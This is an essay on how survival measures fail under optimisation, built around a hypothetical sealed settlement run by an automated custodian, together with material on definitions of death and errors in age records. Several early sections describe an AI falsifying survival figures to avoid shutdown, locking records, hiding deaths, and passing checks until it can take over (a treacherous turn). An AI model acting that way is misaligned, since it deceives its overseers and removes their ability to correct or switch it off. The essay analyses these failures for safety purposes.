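# How measures of human survival fail when they are optimised

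## What are the survival measures, and in what four ways can they fail?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 work on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government relies on them for control. In schools, teachers who drill pupils for a test can raise their scores without teaching them much more. In machine learning, a program that maximises a simplified reward can end up doing something its designers never wanted.

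Survival measures are the numbers used to judge whether people are alive and likely to remain so. The simplest is a headcount. Doctors use vital signs such as pulse and temperature, and people can also be asked how they are. These measures matter for AI safety because anyone who wants a very capable system to keep people alive has to specify that goal in a form the system can check, and such numbers are the obvious candidates. Keeping people alive seems a more modest goal than making them flourish, but how far that reduces what can go wrong depends on the kind of failure.

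### A settlement of 10,000 people

In a hypothetical sealed settlement of 10,000 people, an automated system called the custodian controls the air, food, medicine and doors. Its instruction is to keep everybody alive. The overseer, meaning whoever sets that target and relies on the measurements, is outside the settlement and cannot look in. The overseer receives only data, from three sources. A register lists the living residents, and a clerk strikes off each person who dies. Every resident wears a wristband that transmits pulse, temperature and blood oxygen, and answers a weekly one-question survey about how well they feel, on a scale from 0 to 10.

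*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) provides a notation that fits this case. A system can be in any of a set of states, written s. For the settlement, a state is a complete description of one possible week, including who is breathing, which names are on the register and what the wristbands transmit. The goal, G(s), is a number for how well a state meets what the overseer wants. Here it is the number of residents who are alive, which is harder to define than it looks. The overseer cannot observe G and has to act on a proxy, M(s), a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A survival proxy is a proxy for people being alive, and the settlement has three.

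In the simplest version of the set-up, the overseer picks a cut-off c and accepts every state in which M(s) ≥ c. If M is the register count and c is 9,990, the overseer accepts a week in which 9,990 people are alive and correctly listed. The overseer also accepts a week in which 9,950 people are alive and the clerk has missed forty deaths. A week in which the settlement is empty but the register holds 10,000 names passes too, with a higher count than the other two weeks.

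The discrepancy is the value of the proxy minus the value of the goal in a given state. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy, and show that the effect of optimising M depends heavily on how often very large values of ξ occur. In the three weeks above, ξ is 0, 40 and 10,000. It can also be negative. If the overseer counts wristbands with normal readings, a week with 9,990 living residents might yield a count of 9,900, because some people have a fever and others have left their wristbands by the bath.

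Subtraction only makes sense when both numbers count the same thing, and an average survey answer of 7.2 is not a number of people. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) handles such cases by comparing ranks. A typical state from the top one per cent by the proxy will have a lower goal value than a typical state from the top one per cent by the goal.

Optimisation pressure is how hard somebody selects or changes outcomes to raise the proxy. With a cut-off, the pressure grows as c rises and fewer states pass. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that selection can also work by shifting the odds towards some states, as evolution does from one generation to the next. Besides selecting, the custodian opens valves and hands out drugs, and so brings about the states that the overseer then measures. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that people use "optimisation" for two separate clusters of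 process, and proposes splitting the term. Roughly, selection means picking from a range of options, and control means steering the one course of events there is. This difference affects which failures can happen.

### The four failures

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for any collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy that is caused by optimisation. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier proposed that at least four mechanisms cause such collapses, and he illustrated them with basketball. In the regressional case, height correlates with skill, but the best player, by his account, is only 6 foot 3, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse. In the causal case, someone who notices the correlation and takes up basketball to get taller will not grow. In the extremal case, Robert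 Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 foot 11, needed leg braces to walk. In the adversarial case, a young man who hopes to turn professional might lie about his height.

In the settlement they look like this:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error in the proxy. The overseer compares twelve air-handling designs by the register counts of earlier settlements that used them, and the winner owes part of its lead to a clerk who was slow to record deaths.
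- Extremal Goodhart: at extreme proxy values the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Wristband readings that stay perfect in every resident for years come from bodies on machines, some of them brain-dead.
- Causal Goodhart: an intervention moves the proxy by a path that does not move the goal. The custodian adds a mood-lifting drug to the water, the survey average climbs from 6 to 9, and nobody lives a day longer.
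- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with other aims exploits the fact that somebody uses the proxy to judge or choose. A custodian that is really after control of the settlement's power plant reports 10,000 living residents, because a lower figure would get it shut down.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that these failures tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart. If this order is even roughly right, an overseer who tests a weak custodian and corrects every failure that appears has learned rather little about a strong one.

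### What the overseer uses the figure for

People can use the same register count for different purposes, and those who argue about whether it is a safe target are often thinking of different ones.

The measure may just be a figure the overseer uses to choose between options. This is true of the twelve air-handling designs, provided that nobody who kept the old registers knew that anyone would compare them. Causal Goodhart does not occur here, because the overseer's choice does not change how well a design works or what is on the old registers. Garrabrant distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other kinds by the fact that it goes away when one merely samples a world with a high proxy value instead of intervening to produce that value. Regressional Goodhart is always present in a choice of this kind, since some of the winner's lead is luck or bad paperwork. Extremal Goodhart is a small worry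 with twelve ordinary designs, but a large one if the overseer has a computer search through a billion unusual ones.

Designers may instead make the count the system's final goal, building the custodian to make that number as high as possible and to pursue nothing else. Such a system intervenes constantly, so causal failures become possible, and the easiest way to hold the register at 10,000 may be to lock the file. The custodian need not deceive anyone to do this, because it is doing what its designers built it to do and would do it in full view. Concealment becomes useful to it only if the overseer is likely to notice the locked file and unlock it. The custodian's aim then conflicts with the overseer's, and adversarial Goodhart becomes possible as well.

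Lastly, the overseer may use the count to judge a system that has other aims. The custodian that wants the power plant needs a good figure in the register only while a bad one would have consequences. All four failures are possible here because, as Manheim and Garrabrant explain, an agent can do its damage through any of the other mechanisms. It can make the ordinary error in the proxy worse, push the system to extremes or intervene on the causes of the measurement.

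This last role is also dangerous because the proxy may be perfectly accurate for years. Garrabrant analyses what AI researchers call a treacherous turn in these terms. People want a system that does as they wish forever, but they can only check whether it does so while it is too weak to take over, and a system with some other goal has every reason to pass that check. In the settlement, such a custodian would keep all 10,000 people alive and the register correct until the day the overseer lost the power to switch it off. Until then, the discrepancy would be zero and no audit of the register could find a fault. By contrast, a custodian whose final goal was the register count would still protect the register after that day, whatever happened to the residents.

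The roles can overlap, because an overseer who is only choosing may be choosing among things that act. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies, even if nobody put them there on purpose. Choosing among twelve air filters doesn't carry this risk, but choosing among twelve million candidate custodians, ranked by the register counts they achieve in trials, may.

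### Two meanings of "narrow"

Survival is attractive as a target because it is narrow, but "narrow" can mean either that a target requires little or that it is hard to hit. For example, landing heads and landing on edge are both simple requirements for a coin, but only landing on edge is hard to achieve.

"Narrow target" properly means a target with only one requirement, in this case that people stay alive. Removing requirements can only enlarge the set of states that qualify. A week in which 10,000 residents are alive, free and content meets this target, but so does a week in which 10,000 residents are alive in prisons or hospital wards. "Narrow" can also mean hard to hit, and whether survival is hard to hit depends on the world. Humans need oxygen, regular food and a particular range of temperatures, so most of the ways a powerful system could rearrange a planet would leave nobody alive.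 Survival may therefore be narrow in both senses, but showing that it is narrow in one sense does not show that it is narrow in the other.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* formalises the idea of a measure that requires little of what people care about. Suppose the value of a state depends on n features, such as how well each person is doing or how much beauty there is. A subset proxy depends on only k of those features, where k is smaller than n. Neth distinguishes this from a correlated proxy, which depends on a different feature that correlates with the one people care about.

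The settlement has both kinds of proxy. The register count is a correlated proxy for survival because it counts names in a file, not living people. The wristbands and the survey are also correlated proxies. Survival in turn is a subset proxy for human value as a whole, because it is only one of the many features that make a life worth having. An overseer who decides to care only about survival closes the gap between survival and human value by giving up on all the other features, but this does not make the register count a more accurate measure of how many people are alive.

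That decision makes the fragility of value relevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that human value has many dimensions and that no short description captures them all. He argues that if a powerful system pursues a target that leaves out just one of them, the outcome can be close to worthless, however well it does on the rest. A target of survival alone leaves out nearly all of them, so it is the clearest example of this mistake unless the overseer truly wants nothing beyond survival.

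### Objections to the four classes

The most direct criticism of Garrabrant's list comes from *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, whose main complaint is that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. The usual wording of the law is that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. Suppose, though, that taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, and that a coach picks by height. The coach will miss the best player, but height is no worse a guide than it was before. The critique would reserve the law's name for failures beyond this irreducible error, though it accepts that people tend to underestimate how large the error is at the top of the range.

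This seems right as a point about terminology, and Garrabrant's own remarks partly address it. He calls the regressional kind by far the most benign of the four and says that someone who faces only this kind should still pick the option with the highest proxy value. He and Manheim nonetheless call it the most fundamental effect in their joint paper, because no inexact measure can avoid it. For survival, the label matters less than the size of the error. If the winning settlement's register overstates the number of living people by forty, the overseer needs to know about those forty people whether or not the error counts as a case of Goodhart's law.

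The same critic finds the adversarial class too broad. It includes a company that inflates its earnings because executives receive bonuses for high reported earnings, but it also includes badly shaped incentives of a different kind. One example in the post is a program learning to find its way around a room. Because penalties were plentiful and rewards hard to reach, the program learned to walk out of bounds at once, which ended the episode with a score of zero. Calling both cases "adversarial" does not help anyone fix either. Manheim conceded in his reply that this class was less clear than the rest and needed more work. He also said he had concluded in a later paper that every failure involving several agents is fundamentally a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, adversarial Goodhart has no mechanism of its own and differs from the other classes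 in who causes it and why.

This helps to explain why the classes overlap. Three of them are statistical or causal descriptions and the fourth is about agents, so nobody can show that they exclude each other or cover every case. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together. They also list several mistakes about causes that look like causal Goodhart but produce the regressional or extremal kind, because the person making the mistake only selects and never intervenes. Wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal, is harder to classify. Demski and Garrabrant can describe it as extremal or causal, and they leave open whether it is a fifth type.

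Mateusz (2025), writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, sorts the failures differently in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. The categories are errors about which variables influence which (structure), the shape of that influence (function), and the distribution of the random part. Causal Goodhart is an error about structure, and extremal Goodhart is an error about function. Adversarial Goodhart is one case of the world changing between when the optimiser learns and when it acts.

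Even papers that use the four names sometimes define them differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on AI agents that game the checks on their work, defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that weakens under optimisation pressure. Its example is an agent told to make code fast, where speed correlates with good engineering until the agent optimises for it too hard. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this is extremal Goodhart, because the relation holds in the ordinary range and breaks at high intensity.

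The 2018 version is still the most useful for survival measures, because each class comes with a condition that an overseer can check. The overseer can check whether anybody is selecting on an imperfect number, whether the number has left the range in which people tested it, whether the system acts on the thing it is supposed to report, and whether some agent gains from a good figure. A case can meet several of these conditions at once, but each is still worth checking, because the repair depends on which conditions are met.

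If a dead resident's name is still on the register, the register overcounts the living by one whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. If the clerk forgot to remove the name, a second list with independent errors will give the overseer a better estimate. If the custodian locked the file because the count was its goal, the overseer has to take away the custodian's access, and a second list that the custodian can also edit is no use. If the custodian hid the death in order to stay in operation, Garrabrant mainly suggests keeping the choice of measure secret from it, though he does not expect this to work against an adversary much more intelligent than its overseer.

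## What must be settled before "humans survive" can be measured?

An instruction to keep everybody alive leaves four questions open: what counts as alive, what counts as human, whether particular people must survive or only the species, and for how long. An overseer who picks a measure answers all four, often without noticing, because a register, a wristband and a survey give different results in doubtful cases.

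### What counts as alive

For most of history the line between life and death was easy to draw, because the brain soon dies without blood from the heart and lungs, and they soon fail without the brain. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) recounts how mechanical ventilators broke this link in the mid-twentieth century by keeping blood circulating in patients whose brains had stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed treating irreversible coma as death. Its tests included the absence of brain-stem reflexes and of unaided breathing. Its main reasons were practical, since these patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals.

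American law has had two criteria since then. Under the Maine Legislature's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1983), which follows a 1981 model statute, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing (the circulatory criterion) or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem (the neurological criterion). According to Clinton, the drafters of the model statute deliberately didn't explain how the two criteria relate because they wanted as many states as possible to adopt the statute.

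The legal definition of death varies by place. India uses a brain-stem criterion, so a person there can be legally dead while their heart still beats on a ventilator, as Debroy (2026) explains in *Brain Stem Death*. New Jersey lets people with religious objections opt out of the neurological criterion, a rule that *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes as the most notable exception in the United States. A ventilated patient with such an objection can therefore be legally alive in New Jersey but legally dead in another state. Clinical guidelines can also differ from the law. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes guidelines that allow a declaration of death while the brain still regulates some hormones, although the statute requires the loss of all brain functions. A commission began revising the model statute in 2020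 but stopped in 2023 without reaching a consensus.

A case from Georgia shows how the definition of death affects a count. In February 2025 doctors declared Adriana Smith, a nurse who was about eight weeks pregnant, brain-dead. The hospital kept her on life support until June, when surgeons delivered her son, as the Associated Press reported in *Baby delivered prematurely from brain-dead woman on life support in Georgia* (2025). KFF Health News wrote in *A Brain-Dead Pregnant Woman Was Kept Alive in Georgia* that she came off the ventilator in June "and died", which dates her death months later than the neurological criterion does. In the settlement, a clerk who followed that criterion would have removed her name in February. A wristband would have kept transmitting her pulse until June, but she would not have answered the weekly survey during those months. A custodian short of living residents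 would have a reason to keep such bodies on ventilators.

Some specialists would prefer a single definition of death. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, put a long list of statements to 42 experts from 18 countries and treated a statement as agreed if at least 75 per cent endorsed it. The panel agreed that death should mean the permanent absence of brain function. On this view, a stopped heart matters because it cuts off the brain's blood supply. The panel also concluded that if doctors withdraw life support from an adult and circulation then stops for five minutes, the heart will not restart by itself. The experts agreed much less about the practical tests.

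The panel used "permanent" to mean that the function will not return by itself and that nobody will restore it. "Irreversible", the word in the American statute, suggests that nobody could restore it. This difference arises in a transplant procedure called normothermic regional perfusion. Minutes after a donor is declared dead by the circulatory criterion, surgeons attach a pump that restores blood flow to the heart, liver and kidneys. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that the US transplant network approved its first national policy on the procedure in November 2026. Under the policy, surgeons are to cut open the blood vessels to the head as well as clamp them.

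The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that a person is dead by the circulatory criterion only if nobody is going to restart the circulation, and in these donors somebody does restart it. Under the brain-based definition, the donor still counts as dead, provided that no blood reaches the brain. But Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon, told NPR that surgical teams had seen signs of life in cases where blood did reach the brain. A wristband on such a donor would show a death and then, a few minutes later, a recovery.

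### Minds that give no outward sign

An overseer who cares about minds more than bodies might want a looser criterion for death. The philosopher Robert Veatch argued that a person dies when they permanently lose consciousness, even if the brain stem keeps the body breathing. Clinton describes a reply by the philosopher Elizabeth Linehan, who thought Veatch had confused consciousness with the ability to interact with others. In her view, nobody can be certain that a brain with some remaining function has no consciousness.

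Later research has strengthened her case. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. They put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same tasks. Doctors call this cognitive motor dissociation, in which a patient's brain responds to a command but the patient makes no visible response.

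The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled data on 353 adults at six centres. Trained staff first tested each patient at the bedside. Researchers then gave commands while recording brain activity by functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. Of the 241 patients who made no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded in at least one brain recording.

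About half of the 60 had already shown some sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. Among patients whom staff had rated comatose or vegetative, the published percentages imply that about 28 of 140 responded, or one in five. The patients were also a convenience sample, and the share who responded ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, so 25 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the rate among all unresponsive patients.

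The tests also fail to detect some conscious people. Of 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 responded on a recording, so the lack of a recorded response is poor evidence that a patient is unconscious.

All 241 unresponsive patients had a heartbeat, so wristbands would have counted them all as alive. But pulse, temperature and blood oxygen could not have shown which 60 were following instructions. None of the patients would have answered the survey. If the overseer counted people who didn't answer as dead, it would leave out at least 60 people who could understand a request and act on it in the only way open to them.

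### What counts as human

Suppose the custodian freezes 3,000 residents and promises to thaw them once medicine has improved. No known technique can revive a frozen human body. The wristbands show 3,000 people without a pulse. The survey average now covers only the 7,000 who still answer, and it may well go up.

Whether the frozen residents stay on the register depends on how the clerk defines death. If death is a loss of function that nobody could ever reverse, the clerk has to predict what medicine will ever be able to do. If it is a loss that nobody will reverse, the residents are dead only if the custodian never revives them, and the custodian can keep their names on the register for centuries by putting off the attempt. Procaccio and colleagues wrote their definition for hospitals, where the doctors who withdraw life support have already decided against resuscitation. It works much less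 well when the custodian who might revive people also wants a high count of survivors.

Stored embryos are genetically human, and many can resume growing after thawing. The brain-based definition does not classify them, because it concerns the loss of brain function and an embryo has not yet had any. Wristbands, surveys and a register of people who have been born all leave embryos out. But if the overseer writes "living human organisms" into the target to be thorough, a freezer with 10,000 embryos satisfies it even if nobody is left in the settlement.

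Pregnancy makes it harder to decide who counts as a living human. In the spring of 2025, Adriana Smith was pregnant and on life support after being declared brain-dead. Monitors in her room could have picked up two heartbeats, since cardiac activity in a pregnancy is generally detectable from about six weeks. A register that used the neurological criterion for death and listed only people who had been born would have included neither mother nor child.

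An upload is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, built from a detailed scan. Nobody has made one of a human being, but a very capable system might. An upload has no pulse, so a wristband cannot count it, and the clerk would need a new rule to decide whether the person's name stays on the register. An upload could answer the survey under its existing rules by typing a number from 0 to 10. Because software is easy to copy, a million copies of the upload could each submit an answer.

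People disagree about whether this is survival. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has said that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. He thinks most would also call it death if the rapid industrialisation of Earth destroyed their bodies, even if a copy of their brain was stored and later run in a simulation. He bases this impression on conversations, not a poll. Yudkowsky has said that his fear of extinction does not depend on preserving biological humans, according to *Unpicking Extinction*, an essay comparing views on the end of humanity. The two remarks are compatible, because Soares was describing what people mean by their own death, and Yudkowsky was talking about what would make the future worth having. An overseer acting for the 10,000 residents has to know which of these they care about, and they may not all agree.

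The same problem arises with heavily altered descendants. *Unpicking Extinction* considers a future in which humanity gradually changes into something else, perhaps no longer made of flesh. One reader replied that this would technically be the extinction of *Homo sapiens* but that there was obviously nothing bad about it, and pointed out that people already alter themselves with transplants and hormone treatment. The reader thought it would be very different if an enhanced minority killed everyone else, because the survivors would be murderers and hardly worthy successors.

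A register that adds the children of listed residents would include every generation, however much the descendants had changed, because the clerk would never have a reason to exclude a particular child. The wristbands would raise an alarm at the first redesigned body with a resting pulse of 20, but the alarms would stop once somebody adjusted the normal range. If the custodian had bred or built the descendants to be content, the survey would record the change as an improvement.

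### These people or the species

Biologists who work on endangered animals estimate a species' minimum viable population, the fewest individuals it needs to persist. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* defines this as the smallest population that has a 99 per cent chance of persisting for 100 years and keeps more than 90 per cent of its genetic diversity. To estimate it, researchers run a computer model of births, deaths, inbreeding and bad luck many times, and look for the smallest starting size at which the population survives in enough of the runs.

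Researchers have modelled populations of Neanderthals, who were close to humans. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* tried starting populations from 50 to 5,000 and found that, with inbreeding and chance as the only threats, only the population of 50 risked dying out. *Living on the edge* treated a Neanderthal population as extinct once it fell below 5,000. The figure of 50 was a simulation result, while 5,000 was a cut-off the modellers chose, but an overseer looking for a safe minimum could adopt either. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* warns that estimates of the minimum are unusually sensitive to small changes in a model. It adds that planners who use such an estimate as both the minimum and the maximum keep the population near the threshold indefinitely, which makes any error in the estimate more serious.

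Even the cautious figure of 5,000 is only one in 1.6 million of the roughly eight billion people alive. A system told to preserve the species could protect 5,000 people, let everyone else die and still meet its target. In the settlement, it could meet the target even if it let half the residents die.

The two targets can diverge even without a catastrophe. If lifespans stay as they are, almost everyone now alive will be dead in 120 years, yet the species may be thriving. Conversely, all 10,000 residents could live to a great age but have no children, and the settlement would end up empty without anyone dying early. *Unpicking Extinction* summarises the work of the philosopher Émile Torres, who distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. People who object to the killing object to the process, while those who want there to be humans in a thousand years object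 to the state, however gently it comes about.

A headcount alone does not distinguish between these targets. If all 10,000 residents die and 10,000 newcomers move in, the total on the register is unchanged, and only comparing names would reveal the deaths. Wristbands have the same weakness unless each one is tied to a particular body. The survey average does not depend on population size, so it would be 10 if there were only one survivor and that person answered 10.

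### For how long

The chance that a species survives depends heavily on the period in question. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* assumes a constant yearly rate of extinction, written μ, and gives the probability that humanity lasts beyond t years as

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where T is the total lifetime of the species. The paper rules out rates above 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, because humanity would then be unlikely to have lasted as long as it has. At exactly that rate, humanity has a 99.3 per cent chance of surviving another century, a 50 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years and about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving 100,000. "Humans will probably survive" is therefore true over the first period and false over the last, with no change in the danger.

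Once the period is fixed, we must still decide whether the population has to stay above the threshold throughout or only be above it at the end. *A comparison of population viability measures* computes both the chance that a population is at or below a threshold at the end of the period and the chance that it drops below the threshold at any point along the way. Suppose the settlement shrinks to 3,000 people in year 40, perhaps because 7,000 have died, and recovers to 10,000 by year 100. With a threshold of 5,000, it passes the first test but fails the second.

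The overseer measures weekly, and good results one week don't guarantee good results the next. If the custodian feeds everybody on next year's seed grain, all the figures look excellent until the food runs out. The overseer could instead add up the headcounts over a century, but then 10,000 people living for fifty years, with nobody alive afterwards, would score the same as 5,000 people living for a hundred, because both total 500,000 years of life.

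Measuring individual survival also requires deciding whether deaths from old age count. If every death counts as a failure, the custodian has a reason to keep dying residents on life support for as long as it can. If natural deaths do not count, the overseer should have someone other than the custodian certify which deaths were natural.

### Three goals

Different answers to these questions produce different goals. Three of them cover most of what people seem to mean by human survival, in order of rising demand:

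- Some humans exist. It does not matter who they are, how many there are or how they live.
- The people now alive go on living. Each resident remains alive as the same person, and newcomers do not make up for a death.
- The people now alive go on living in a way they would accept.

For the settlement in state s, let G₁(s) be 1 if any humans are alive and 0 if none are. Let G₂(s) be the number of present residents who are still alive, and G₃(s) the number of those survivors who find their own lives acceptable. G₃ can never exceed G₂, and G₁ is 1 whenever G₂ is at least 1. If the custodian keeps all 10,000 residents under permanent sedation against their wishes, G₁ is 1, G₂ is 10,000 and G₃ is 0. If the residents have died and 5,000 strangers live in their place, G₁ is still 1, but G₂ and G₃ are 0.

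This ordering applies at any one moment. Over centuries, humans will continue to exist only if some are born, which the other two goals do not require, so an overseer who wants both the residents and the species to last has to specify both goals.

"Would accept" is the hardest phrase to define. A resident whom the custodian has drugged may accept anything. Another might agree to a hundred small changes, one at a time, and end up with a life they would have refused at the start. This is one reason Soares doubts that a system with some concern for people's wishes would treat them well. A better standard is whether residents would have accepted the life before the custodian altered them, given an accurate description of it. Even this is imperfect, because people sometimes come to value lives they once dreaded, and for good reasons. The weekly survey comes closest of the three measures, but it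 records how residents feel now, which the custodian may have influenced.

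## How far does measurement error mislead when the outcome is life or death?

A survival measure contains some error even when nobody tampers with it. A clerk may mistype a date, a sensor may slip, or a resident may answer the survey in a bad mood. The damage from regressional Goodhart depends on how large these errors can get and on whether the goal is a quantity that can keep rising or a yes-or-no fact, such as being alive.

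### The size of the effect

In the simplest model that Manheim and Garrabrant give, the error ξ in M = G + ξ follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that G is normal too, that the error is independent of G, and that we measure both from their averages, so that each has a mean of zero. If the proxy reads m, the expected value of the goal is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

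Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The fraction is the share of the variance in readings that comes from real differences rather than error.

To see why, call the fraction b. The covariance of G and M, which measures how far they move together, equals Var(G), because the error is independent of the goal. The variance of M is Var(G) + Var(ξ). The covariance of G − bM with M is therefore Var(G) − b(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), which is zero because b = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). In this model, zero covariance implies independence. Learning that M = m therefore leaves the average of G − bM at zero, so the expected value of G is bm.

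If a survey's errors vary as much as the residents' real wellbeing does, the fraction of the variance in answers that reflects real differences is 0.5. If the average answer is 5 and a resident answers 9, our best estimate of that resident's wellbeing is then 7. For a good thermometer, the fraction might be 0.99, which requires errors about a tenth as widely spread as the real temperatures. If that thermometer reads 2 degrees above average, the person is probably 1.98 degrees above average.

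The same formula applies when the overseer chooses between the twelve air-handling designs. Suppose the number of people each design keeps alive and the error in its register both have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of ten people. On average, the design with the most recorded survivors will show 23 more than the typical design, but will really have kept only 11 or 12 more people alive. With perfect records, the overseer could have gained about 16. The overseer should still pick the design with the highest count, but expect only about half of its recorded advantage to be real.

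### Alive or dead

For a single resident, the goal G is 1 if the person is alive and 0 if not. If the proxy also takes only two values, flagging a resident as alive or not, the formula above no longer applies, because the error now depends on the goal. The error can only be 0 or −1 for a living resident, and 0 or 1 for a dead one. Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how reliably a test detects it, gives the right answer.

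Suppose that 9,900 of the 10,000 residents are alive. The measure correctly flags 99 per cent of the living as alive, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the dead as alive. That produces 9,801 correct flags and 5 false ones, so

P(alive | flagged alive) = 9,801 / (9,801 + 5) ≈ 0.9995

About one in 2,000 residents flagged as alive is dead. The loss is small because few residents are dead in the first place. Even if the measure were worthless and flagged the dead as often as the living, 99 per cent of flagged residents would be alive, because 99 per cent of all residents are. The result can be worse than that only if the measure flags the dead more often than the living. The overseer also cannot do harm by selecting harder, because the measure has no reading higher than "alive".

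This reassurance depends on most people being alive. If only 100 residents were left, the same measure would flag 99 of them as alive, but also 495 of the 9,900 dead, so only one flagged resident in six would be alive. The overseer could still detect the catastrophe from the total number of flags. If F is the number of flags and A is the number of people alive, then on average F = 0.99A + 0.05(10,000 − A), so A = (F − 500)/0.94. With 594 flags, that gives 100 survivors. But the calculation assumes that the error rates stayed the same during the catastrophe, which may well be false.

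Adding up the flags into a headcount brings back some of the earlier problem, because a count can always be a little higher. If 9,900 people are alive and errors affect residents independently, most of the errors cancel out, and chance shifts the count by only about ten people either way. Errors that affect many residents at once do not cancel out. If a clerk stops recording deaths for a year, everyone who died that year is still counted as alive.

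### When the overseer looks for a rare extreme

Yes-or-no measures do badly when the true answer is very rarely "yes". Consider a hypothetical register of 1,000,000 people, of whom 20 are truly over 110. The register lists all 20 correctly, but it also wrongly lists one person in 10,000 as over 110. That adds about 100 false cases to the 20 real ones, so about 83 per cent of the recorded cases are false.

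An error rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for almost any other purpose. To cut the false share to about 5 per cent, the clerk could make only one such mistake in a million records. At one in 10,000, an overseer who rewarded a custodian for the number of residents recorded as over 110 would mostly be rewarding clerical errors.

According to *Centenarian Studies*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on people over 100, most claims to be over 110 and nearly all claims to be over 115 have turned out to be false. Researchers disagree much more about how many errors remain after careful checking.

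The yearly risk of death climbs steeply through adulthood but seems to climb more slowly in extreme old age. Some researchers take this as a sign that ageing itself slows down. Saul Newman, the best-known sceptic, attributes it to errors in the records in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus* (2018).

Suppose a few 40-year-olds are recorded as 50. They are ten years younger than the rest of their group, so they die at a lower rate and their share of the group grows. People whose recorded age is too low die at a higher rate than the rest of their group, so the two kinds of error do not cancel out. Newman introduced age errors at a rate of one in 1,000 at age 50 into the birth cohort of Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman whose 122 years are the longest life on record. By age 100, people with overstated ages made up more than 13 per cent of the group.

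Newman also looked at 280 populations in United Nations data. The slowdown was smallest in the countries with the most complete records, and it disappeared when he adjusted for continent, infant mortality and how fully each country registered births and deaths. His model explained a little over half of the variation between populations. These results support his account but don't prove it, because countries with good records also tend to be richer, and infant mortality reflects health care as well as record-keeping.

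Newman's 2024 preprint, *The global pattern of centenarians highlights deep problems in demography*, used UN estimates for 236 states and territories from 1970 to 2021 to calculate what share of people in their early eighties reached 100. In 2021 Kenya ranked fourth by this measure but 213th for life expectancy at birth. Norway ranked 76th, but tenth for life expectancy. Malawi was in the top three for reaching 100 every year from 1983 to 2011, despite having one of the lowest life expectancies in the world.

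Newman thinks undetected age errors are a simpler explanation than health or migration, but he accepts that he can't prove this from documents. He told Michigan Public (2024) that if somebody arrives at a hospital without papers, no machine there can measure their age. Newer tests estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, and they tend to give very old people a lower age than their papers do. Newman suspects the papers are wrong, while most researchers in that field conclude that these people have aged slowly.

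One illustration in the preprint seems to be wrong. In it, a hundred 40-year-olds mixed into a million 50-year-olds make up the entire recorded group by age 100. That error rate, one in 10,000, is a tenth of the rate Newman used for Calment's cohort. Scaling down his earlier result gives the 40-year-olds a share of about 1.5 per cent.

### The demographers' replies

Newman (2018), in *Plane inclinations*, argued that rare age errors could explain why death rates appeared to level off among Italians over 105. The most precise reply came from Kenneth Wachter, a demographer who had co-written the Italian study. As Wachter (2018) explains in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*, Newman's model assumes that between one person in 4,000 and one in 800 is ten years younger than recorded. It also implies that only about one 100-year-old in 16,000 lives to 110. By these figures, between 80 and 95 per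 cent of the recorded 110-year-olds would really be 100.

Wachter does not find this credible, because the researchers had collected a birth registration for every person over 110 in the study. Italian officials entered births in order in a separate bound volume for each year and municipality, so a clerk could hardly have put a birth in the wrong decade. Wachter applies the arithmetic from the example of the million records in reverse. He starts from evidence that the extreme records are mostly genuine and concludes that the error rate must be far lower than Newman assumed.

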